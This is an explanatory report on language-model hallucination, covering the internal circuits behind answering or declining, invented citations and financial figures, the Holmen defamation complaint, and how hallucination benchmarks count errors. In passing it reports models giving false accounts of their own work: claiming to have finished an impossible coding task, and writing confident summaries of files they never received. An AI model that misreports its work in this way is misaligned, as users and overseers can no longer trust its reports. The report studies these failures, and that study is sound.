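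To find the source of the decision, they attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward block. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed every gate open or shut. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Parts that push towards answering tend to be in earlier layers, and parts that push towards declining in later ones. In many failures, the later push towards declining was too small to cancel the earlier push towards answering.

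Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the output of each group by up to three. The table gives the average error rates for the ten models.

| Change to the model | Answers an unanswerable question | Declines an answerable one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen the parts that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Strengthen the parts that favour declining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Multiplying the strength of the answering parts by ten almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but many unanswerable questions still got an answer even when the declining parts were multiplied by 1,000.

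Removing either set of parts made models answer more often, so the picture of an accelerator and a weak brake is too simple. Without the parts that favour declining, models switched from declining to answering in 17.1% of cases and the other way in 7.8%, as expected. But removing the parts that favour answering also produced more answers, with 31.7% of cases switching to an answer and only 3.4% switching to declining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Without them, Qwen 3.5 4B tended to give unanswerable questions a higher margin than answerable ones.

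Nguyen and colleagues study only questions that have no answer, and exclude wrong answers to answerable ones. Their study would apply if a social worker asked what Mr Hale's 2019 scan had shown, because the note mentions no scan. It applies less directly to the summary, where nobody asked about a scan and the model added one after several sentences that it could support. A margin measured before the model's first word cannot show what happened when it added the scan.

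### Why records are easy to invent

Once a model has started to answer, the form of a record makes the rest easy. Suppose a doctor asks for research on warfarin and falls, and the model supplies this constructed example of a fabricated citation:

> Halvorsen, P. and Whitcombe, R. (2019). Warfarin and recurrent falls in patients living alone. *Journal of Community Geriatrics*, 14(3), 211–219.

| Field | Why the filling looks right | What would expose it |
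|---|---|---|
| Authors | Two surnames with initials, as in countless real references | Neither author's list of publications includes the article |
| Year | Recent enough to be useful | The journal published no such article that year |
| Title | It repeats the words of the doctor's question | A search for the exact title finds nothing |
| Journal | It combines words common in the titles of medical journals | A library catalogue has no entry for it |
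| Volume and issue | A journal founded in 2006 would reach volume 14 in 2019 | The issue's table of contents |
| Pages | Nine pages is a normal length, and the last number is higher than the first | Another article occupies those pages |

A model has seen many references, so it can fill each field of a citation with something of the right type that also agrees with the other fields. Ordinary prose can be vague, as in "several studies have linked warfarin to bleeding after falls". But a citation has no customary way to mark a field as unknown, so a model that has written "Halvorsen, P." has to continue with something. For every test in the right-hand column, the reader has to look something up outside the text.

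Case numbers and laboratory results have the same weakness. A court's case number usually combines a year with a serial number, and a blood test result consists of a value, a unit and a normal range. A rigid format can even make an invention look established. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* points out that the names of bacteria follow a global standard, so a well-formed name for a fictional species looks as authentic as a real one.

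The answer about Karpathy was a different kind of false citation. It gave the title of a real paper, and only the link between author and paper was false, which makes it a conflation and a wrong relational fact. A checker who only confirms that each cited work exists would miss this error.

Misplaced recognition could also help explain invented references, which the singleton argument does not account for well. If an author's name or a research topic appears often in a model's training data, the model may not decline to answer, even if it cannot retrieve a particular title.

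### Summaries that fill in missing figures

The clearest measurements of a model filling in a form come from finance. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* further trained one copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. A second copy also received 500 examples of financial questions and answers and 2,000 of calculations. Each model then summarised 240 texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from American companies' annual reports.

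The study sorted invented quantities by how hard they are to detect. *Overt* ones include a currency, as in "USD 1.3 billion", so a program can find them by their form. *Covert-explicit* ones lack the currency, as in "3.3 billion". *Covert-implicit* ones are unsupported claims about quantities, such as "revenue increased", and detecting them requires understanding the text.

| Model | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
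|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

(The study's abstract gives 98% for the last model's overt inventions, but its tables give 90.8%.)

The figures for the original model are too high because the detector often flagged correct statements. It flagged some dollar amounts that the model had copied accurately from annual reports, and most of the 17.9% were faithful paraphrases. The same fault could inflate the other models' scores wherever the source contains amounts.

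Half the texts contained no absolute amounts. These give a cleaner test, because any sum of money in their summaries must be invented. The original model included a sum of money in 0.8% of these summaries, compared with 96.7% after training on financial writing and 90.0% with the additional training. The increase is too large to be explained by detector errors.

One source text reported that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%, without giving an amount. The original model repeated the 142%. The model trained on financial writing reported total revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million and a decline in operating income, none of which was in the text. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of this model's summaries. Half the summaries by the model with the additional training contained "USD 1011 million".

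The further training evidently taught these models which figures a financial summary usually contains, and they included those figures whether or not the source did. Mr Hale's scan could have been invented for the same kind of reason. Summaries of medical histories often list earlier investigations, so a model might add one when the note mentions none.

Poor arithmetic does not explain the inventions. A copy trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of a set of financial problems, compared with none for the original, so a model can calculate better and still invent more. The study concludes that calculation training makes invention worse, but this is based on the texts that contain amounts, where the overt rate rose from 69.2% to 91.7% and the detector is less reliable. On texts without amounts, the rate fell.

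The study also did not examine the models' internals. Training may have weakened an internal signal that normally holds back unsupported figures, or it may have taught the models to imitate examples full of figures, an explanation that requires no such signal.

### Answers about images that are not there

Asking about a missing file is an even simpler test of whether a model recognises that it has nothing to base an answer on. OpenAI removed images from prompts that asked about them and counted how often its models still answered. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, by Hetzscholdt, reports that the reasoning model o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and the later GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The essay names Claude as its writer and quotes these figures second-hand, so they deserve less weight than OpenAI's own account would.

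If the figures are right, the rate of this kind of invention fell by about nine-tenths between two models from the same company, so it is not a fixed property of language models. The essay also reports that in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task. That test measures whether a model admits failure, so the 29% is not evidence that answers about missing images have become more common again.

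The same thing can happen in ordinary use when a scanned document has no readable text, or software cuts off a long file, and the model receives no error message. The model still has the file's name and the user's request, and may write a summary based on what they suggest the document contains. The summary also misleads the user by implying that the model has read the file.

### The complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

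Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to a complaint filed for him by the privacy organisation noyb (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. The two boys had supposedly been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. ChatGPT added that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison and that the case had shocked the nation.

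Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime. But he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to that between his own. Like the warfarin citation, the story supplies every expected detail, with a place, a month, a verdict and a sentence. The true details made it more dangerous, because anyone who knew Holmen could have confirmed them. Dawn quotes him as fearing that people would think "there is no smoke without fire".

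The source of those details is unknown. ChatGPT may have learned a little about Holmen in training, and that could have stopped it from declining, as Karpathy's name did in Claude. It may also have guessed, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and having three sons is not unusual. The source of the error is clearer in a similar case, where ChatGPT described a longtime court reporter as a criminal. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* attributes this to a mix-up between the reporter and the cases he covered.

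The complaint is based on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law, which also applies in Norway. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict the use of his data, and suggested a fine. Such fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

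OpenAI warns users that output "may not always be accurate". noyb treats this as an admission that the company cannot meet the accuracy requirement, and one of its lawyers argued that a small disclaimer does not make up for spreading false information. Wrong answers are difficult to correct because a model does not store its answers as entries that somebody can edit. heise online reports that when noyb complained about a wrong date of birth in 2024, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

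ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen. noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's ability to search the web. If that is right, the story stopped because the model now has a source to draw on, not because it has become better at recognising what it does not know. noyb's case page still lists the complaint as pending. noyb had argued that the Norwegian authority should handle it because OpenAI's Dublin office made no real decisions about the model, but by 30 June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority.

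### Mechanism or rival explanation

Much of this fits the first, statistical explanation, in which pretraining leads a model to guess and later training can teach it to decline. Claude shows both stages when it completes the sentence about Batkin with a sport but declines to answer the question about him. Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest a mechanism for the second stage, in which later training connects declining to a signal for unfamiliar names that pretraining had already produced.

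Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to read the commit-abstain circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. This raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. These figures imply that the model also answered somewhat fewer unanswerable questions. A badly placed threshold therefore cannot be the only fault, because moving it would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, as in the table of error rates for the circuit. The models contained useful information that their own decisions did not fully use, which is why Nguyen and colleagues call hallucination a failure of control and not of knowledge.

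That description may be too strong. Unanswerable test questions can have recognisable wording, for instance when they ask about the future, and a network could learn the wording without detecting what a model knows. The trained network improved decisions by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two sets of questions it had not seen, which makes this possibility less likely but doesn't exclude it. Nguyen and colleagues call for more tests to rule out superficial cues.

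It is uncertain whether the same circuits operate in the most capable current assistants. The pattern recurs across five families of recent open models, and Nguyen and colleagues obtained similar gains with two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters. However, the effects that Ferrando and colleagues found were weaker in larger models, and the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has since replaced, consists of a few worked examples. Reasoning models also write at length before they answer, so the decision may depend on those intermediate steps rather than on the state before the first word.

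The two explanations lead to different predictions about whose birthdays a model will invent most often. If only missing facts mattered, it should invent birthdays equally often for any two people whose birthdays were absent from its training data. If recognition also matters, it should do so more often for the person whose name appeared there many times. An experimenter could test this by training a model on texts that mention some fictional people often and others rarely, but never give their birthdays, and then asking for the birthdays of both groups.

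## How the errors are counted

Anyone who ran that experiment would have to decide how to count the invented birthdays, and such decisions greatly affect published hallucination rates. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from zero to about 60%.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 33 models for a biography of himself. He found no false statements in the answers of 13 of them, including Opus 4.5, and concluded that "zero-hallucination is achievable". The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* draws the opposite conclusion from HalluHard, a test in which Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. Wu and colleagues put the same model at 13.9% on PRISM, and the scores Kalai and colleagues published imply that it got about 30% of SimpleQA questions wrong. All these figures could be correct, because they count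 different things.

### One set of answers, three rates

The same set of answers can produce very different error rates, depending on which total the wrong answers are divided by. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult closed-book questions. The model answered 46.9% correctly and 26.5% wrongly, and abstained on the other 26.6%. The table divides the wrong answers by three different totals for both Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that got 20.9% wrong and abstained on only 5.7%.

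| Wrong answers as a share of | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Questions the model answered | 36.1% | 22.2% |
| Questions it did not get right | 49.9% | 78.6% |

Mythos 5 looks better than Sonnet 5 in the first two rows and much worse in the last, so someone could use the same data to argue that it hallucinates less or that it hallucinates more.

Artificial Analysis, the company that runs AA-Omniscience, calls the result of the last row's formula the hallucination rate. This rate shows how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, but it can rise when the model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, although it makes no new mistakes.

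The middle row is more useful to a social worker who reads a model's answers, because it estimates the chance that a given answer is false. She would also need the abstention rate, since a model could reach an error rate of zero by answering almost no questions.

Anthropic's main measure is a *net score*, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Sonnet 5 scores 0.20 and Mythos 5 scores 0.53. Models with very different error rates can have the same net score. A model with 60% right and 40% wrong scores 0.20, and so does one with 20% right and no errors. The newer Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reports that its net score is slightly lower.

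### Short closed-book questions

In both AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA, each question has one short reference answer. A second model compares the tested model's answer with the reference and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

*SimpleQA Failure Analysis* describes F1, SimpleQA's summary score, as the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On AA-Omniscience, Sonnet 5 correctly answered 46.9% of all questions and 63.9% of those it attempted, which would give an F1 of 54%.

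OpenAI's grading instructions for SimpleQA require a numerical answer to match the reference to the reference's last significant figure. If the reference is "120k" citations, 124,000 is correct and 113,000 is wrong, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. Any score that penalises errors therefore penalises a vague wrong number less than a precise one.

SimpleQA also had some wrong reference answers and near-duplicate questions. In 2025 researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

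Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, drew 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics in six domains, among them law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has a different leader for each measure:

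- Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right.
- Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.
- Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4% of the questions it did not get right.

Fable 5.1's net score is 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 69% of those it did not get right. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it must have answered at most about half the questions correctly. The measures also gave different rankings when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy and Claude models first for low hallucination rates.

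None of these figures estimates how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to be hard. Error rates also depend on which hard questions are used. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9% on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set, which leaves 27.0% wrong. On AA-Omniscience, it got 21.7% wrong.

### Long answers, claim by claim

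A biography or a case summary contains many statements, so a single label of right or wrong loses most of the information. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which has four steps:

1. A model writes a biography.
2. A second model splits the text into short claims, each with one piece of information.
3. A checker looks for support for each claim in Wikipedia.
4. The score is the share of claims that have support.

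The result depends on how the second model splits the text into claims. The faulty summary of Mr Hale's note has five errors, but it could yield seven false or unsupported claims out of 11. The wrong pronoun makes two claims false, that Ruth fell and that she did not lose consciousness. The invented scan adds two more claims, that it took place and that it showed nothing abnormal.

Scoring a model by the share of its claims that are supported also rewards brevity, because a model that writes one safe sentence scores 100%. To correct for this, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 to combine that share with a second figure, the number of supported claims divided by the number a reader would want, up to a maximum of 1. If a reader wants 20 claims and the model gives five supported ones, the second figure is 0.25.

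MonperrusBench counts the false statements in biographies of Monperrus written by language models, without adjusting for their length. The longest biography was eight times the length of the shortest, which came from GPT-5-nano, one of the 13 models without errors. Several of these 13 models used phrases such as "I don't have", so they may have avoided errors partly by saying little. The test's strength is that its author, Monperrus, knows the truth about his own life, including details that no public source records. But it has only one subject, and each model answered once.

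HalluHard is a much harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each one. According to C4DT's *HalluHard*, a catalogue entry from a Swiss research centre on digital trust, the software checks individual claims against web pages, and the designers aimed to make hallucinations as likely as possible. The 60% for Opus 4.5 was therefore measured under deliberately difficult conditions, while Monperrus's zero comes from a single easy request.

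### Agreement with a source

The lowest published rates come from tests in which the model summarises a text it has been given. The best known is the leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells tools for finding and correcting hallucinations. Vectara asks each model to summarise an article without using any other knowledge. Its detection program, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. If the score is below 0.5, the whole summary counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5.

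Counting the summaries that contain a false claim gives a much higher error rate than counting the false claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a summary with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim. The same model could truthfully be described as 99% accurate per claim or as making errors in 18% of its summaries.

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately as an answer rate. A model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to summarise difficult articles, but its answer rate would fall.

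The test material matters at least as much. On Vectara's original set of about 1,000 articles, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%. In November 2025 Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, including technical manuals and legal and medical texts. The lowest rate on the new set was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had more than 10%. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) lists a model from Ant Group as the most recent leader, with 1.8%. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* dates the last update to 11 May 2026.

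FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google researchers released at the end of 2024, penalizes evasive answers. Three models from different companies grade each answer, first on whether it does what the user asked and then on whether the supplied document supports all of it. An answer that fails the first check counts as a failure, even if it is accurate.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists both Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience under factuality, but they measure different things. Vectara's figure is the share of summaries that contain an unsupported claim. AA-Omniscience's figure is the share of wrong answers among difficult questions the model failed to get right from memory. A model can therefore have 3% on the first and 50% on the second.

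### Questions about values that are not there

Neither kind of test isolates an invention like Mr Hale's scan, but HALC-Bench comes closer. It uses 14 transcripts of companies' calls with investors, all published after the models' training data ended. For each transcript, it includes subjects that are never mentioned, with a plausible claim about each one. For example, DocuSign's transcript doesn't mention emissions, and the test claim is that the company reported 8,700 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

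A program searched the transcript for three to eight related keywords to confirm that a subject was missing, and a person reviewed the claims that passed. Each transcript was then placed near the beginning, middle or end of a very long collection of documents, some of which discuss the same subject for other companies. The only correct reply is that the transcript does not mention the figure.

| Model | Correct replies, August 2026 | Length of the collection in tokens |
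|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, with search tools | 100% | 850,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 1,000,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 200,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 850,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.2% | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.3% | 250,000 |

The models in the ranking were not tested under quite the same conditions. Fable 5 searched the collection as a file, while the others had to read all of it, and the collections differed in length by a factor of five or more.

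A larger weakness is that all 204 questions have the same correct reply. A program that always wrote "not mentioned" would score 100%, even if it could not find figures that are there. A fair version would include questions about values that the transcripts do give. The scoring also counts "no" as a fabrication, on the grounds that it implies the transcript gives a different value. From some models, "no" may mean only that nothing in the transcript supports the claim.

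### Measures for numbers, relations and records

All these benchmarks score an answer as right or wrong, or give a score to the whole text. Errors in quantities can be measured more informatively, by how far the answer is from the correct value.

A scorer first has to convert the units. Suppose the true distance is 12 km and a program compares four answers with it in different ways.

| Answer | Same text | Same number | Within 5% after conversion | Log ratio |
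|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 m | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| 12.4 km | No | No | Yes | 0.01 |
| 12 miles | No | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| 120 km | No | No | No | 1.00 |

Comparing the text rejects 12,000 m, even though it is exactly right. Comparing only the numbers accepts 12 miles, which is the mistake in Mr Hale's summary. Converting the units and then allowing a tolerance gives sensible results for all four, but the right tolerance depends on the use. A 5% error in a distance rarely matters, but a patient's date of birth has to be exact.

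The last column gives the size of the error as a *log ratio*:

error = |log₁₀(answer / true value)|

A tenfold error scores 1 in either direction, so 15 mg and 0.15 mg are equally far from a true dose of 1.5 mg. As percentages, these errors would be +900% and −90%. Some mistakes produce recognisable scores. A misplaced decimal point gives a whole number, and confusing miles with kilometres gives 0.21.

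Suppose two models each copy 100 doses. Model A gets ten of them wrong by 3%, and model B gets two wrong by a factor of ten. Model A's error rate is 10% and model B's is 2%, so model B looks five times better. But the average log ratio is 0.0013 for model A and 0.02 for model B, which makes model B about 15 times worse. For a blood-thinning drug, the average log ratio is the better measure.

The log ratio does not work for dates. Giving a birth year as 1957 instead of 1975 produces an error of only 0.004, which is less than a 1% error in a distance would produce. Date errors are better measured as a difference in days or years, and errors in Celsius temperatures as a difference in degrees, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

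For relational facts, a tester can compare a model's answers with one another, as Lin and colleagues did. An *inverse check* tests whether a model that identifies Ruth as Daniel's sister also identifies Daniel as her brother. A *symmetry check* applies to relations that hold in both directions, such as "is married to" or "is a cousin of", and to straight-line distances. Monperrus describes a related method, Drowzee, which applies logical rules to facts from Wikipedia to produce new test questions. Its creators reported hallucination rates from 24.7% to 59.8% for six models.

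Distances must also satisfy the *triangle inequality*, meaning that going directly from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. Suppose a model puts Mr Hale's home 12 km from the clinic, the clinic 9 km from the hospital, and the home 30 km from the hospital. The route through the clinic would be only 21 km, so at least one of the figures is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The test also misses any error that multiplies every distance by the same factor, such as writing "miles" for "km" every time.

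Invented records need a different test, in which someone looks up each citation. The count should separate three outcomes: the record exists and matches the description, it exists but differs, or the search finds nothing. If 24 of 40 citations match, six differ and ten cannot be found, 25% of the records are missing, but 40% of the citations are unusable. Checking only whether each record exists would count the six as correct. A failed search is strong evidence of invention when the citation is to a published judgment or journal article, which ought to be in a public index. It is much weaker evidence for a hospital scan, because the searcher may not have access to the right files.

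### Errors made by the graders

Most of these tests use a program to identify false statements, and that program also makes mistakes. To measure them, Monperrus gave five models a list of the false statements he had found in all the biographies and asked each model which ones appeared in a particular biography. He scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged statements that really were errors with the share of errors the model found. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.29, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.81.

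Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 0.93. It found 87.5% of the errors, and 98.7% of the statements it flagged were real errors. Its own biography of Monperrus contained four false statements, so it was much better at matching a text to a list than at writing an accurate text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well graders find errors without a list.

Graders of summaries face that harder task. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed and had people label them. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time on these summaries. The labels include "questionable" and "benign" because people do not always agree that an unsupported statement is a fault. A summary that adds "the capital of France" after "Paris" goes beyond its source, but few readers would object.

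*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, acknowledges the limits of existing detectors. It proposes FaithJudge, which shows a grader model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled, and reports that these examples substantially improve the grader's verdicts.

Grader errors distort low hallucination rates most. Suppose a grader catches 90% of hallucinated summaries but also flags 5% of good ones. If a model hallucinates in 20% of its summaries, the grader reports 22%, which is close. If a model hallucinates in 2%, the grader reports 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the summaries it flags are fine. The tenfold difference between the models shrinks to about threefold. Testers can correct for this if they know the grader's two error rates, but to learn those rates they need people to check a sample of its verdicts. Without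 that check, a gap of one or two points near the top of a leaderboard may be due more to grader errors than to a real difference between the models.

Strict scoring of notation can have an even larger effect. For example, Mistral's result on scientific notation rose from 0.5% to 99.6% after an audit.

### Leaked questions and misleading averages

A model can also score well because the questions were in its training data. Vectara keeps its articles private for this reason, but this prevents outsiders from repeating the test, and the current version of HHEM is also closed. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the two parts differed by an average of 0.2 points, so there is little sign that publishing the questions has raised scores.

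Test questions can be poor even if they are kept private. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) argues that a hallucination measure lacks validity if experts in the subject did not help create its data.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues attribute the lack of a common framework for these benchmarks to the unsettled meaning of "hallucination". PRISM, by Wu and colleagues, uses the word broadly. It converts every result to a score out of 100, subtracts that score from 100 to get a hallucination rate, and averages the rate over four kinds of error. An open-ended answer that earns four points out of five therefore counts as a 20% hallucination rate, even if it contains nothing false. One of the four kinds of error is failure to follow instructions, which includes exceeding a length limit and using a comma after being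 told not to.

The 13.9% for Opus 4.5 is the average of 13.8% for wrong knowledge, 6.4% for missing knowledge, 19.7% for reasoning and 15.8% for instructions. Models that do well on one kind of error do not reliably do well on another. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, is 0.68 between wrong knowledge and reasoning errors, but 0.26 between wrong knowledge and failures to follow instructions.

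An average over similar errors can mislead too, because it doesn't reflect how much harm each error could do. Several models dated Monperrus's doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, and others credited him with a major European research grant he never won. He counts each as one error. Similarly, if a test of case summaries gave one mark per fact, a summary would lose the same mark for dating a scan to the wrong year as for listing ten times the correct dose of warfarin. A clinic choosing a model would learn more from a separate count of doses wrong by a factor of two or more.

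## Whether better models, tools or training remove the errors

A clinic that finds a tenfold dose error in a summary can wait for a better model, connect its current one to a calculator or the clinic's own files, or choose a model trained to say "I don't know". People who think hallucinations are a temporary defect expect such measures to remove them, and cite error rates that fell steeply within a year. Others agree that the average error rate is falling but expect errors to persist where facts are rare or sources are missing, because even a more capable model cannot recall a date that was not in its training data.

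### Successive models on the same test

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a set of hard closed-book questions, in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score at the time, 4.8. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on a version without the easiest questions. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) cites the 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable.

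The table lists right and wrong answers separately because the net score alone doesn't show whether right answers rose or wrong ones fell. The shares are rounded and calculated from published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 17% | 18% |
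| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

According to the newsletter by karozieminski, GPT-5.5's 57% was the highest accuracy recorded on the test at that point. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about the same share right but only 5% wrong. The two versions of the test are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap must come from what the models do when they lack the answer. (The row for Fable 5 combines a hallucination rate of 48%, which arrowtsx (2026), in *Bigger models are not the way*, reported in June, with the accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed in August.)

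Models have also learned more facts. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions, Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right and the later Claude Mythos Preview 60.1%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. But a model that knows more doesn't necessarily invent less. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 1%. It is a tiny model and must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 got 43% right, one of the best results for an open-weight model, but Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that it ranked near the bottom because it seldom declined to answer.

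Errors are rarer in OpenAI's own tests, which are closer to everyday use. According to AIgazine, OpenAI tested three successive reasoning models on prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was worse than its predecessor on both measures, and even GPT-5.2 made a major error in about one response in 17. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its faster models, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

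OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the company's newest flagship model on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra does substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, but the card gives the rates only in a chart. Rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use, according to the card.

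The design may favour newer models. Each conversation is in the set because some earlier model failed on it. If Sol was one of those models, the test partly compares Astra with Sol on conversations where Sol is already known to fail. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

Although errors have become less common over the long term, a new version can still make more of them than a slightly older one. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version makes more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's health test, answers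 became about 12% shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* likewise describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than the slightly older Fable 5.

### What longer reasoning changes

More reasoning hardly helps a model recall a fact. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 5 got 60% right at its second-highest effort setting and 61% at its highest. Both settings involve a lot of reasoning, so a comparison with no reasoning is more informative. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The model got 29.9% right without reasoning and 30.8% with it.

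Reasoning made Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence more accurate, though it did not help the model find more facts. The model's calibration error, a smoothed measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.318 to 0.200. If a program withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, reasoning would raise the share of questions on which it made the right decision, by showing a right answer or withholding a wrong one, from 54.4% to 65.8%.

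Other reasoning models have often guessed when they did not know the answer. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on about 33% of PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and that o4-mini did so on more. The way OpenAI trained these models is a likelier cause of the fabrication than reasoning itself, which some readers blamed. The later GPT-5-mini also reasons, yet it gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini did.

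Reasoning helps far more when the answer can be worked out from the prompt. It helped Gemini 3 with long numbers and Gemma with family puzzles, although it made Gemini worse on numbers of ordinary length. Reasoning also doesn't protect against a false premise. In one trial by arrowtsx, DeepSeek V4 Pro used 7,700 tokens on a programming request with a built-in flaw and wrote the code anyway, while GLM-5.2 pointed out the flaw after about 800.

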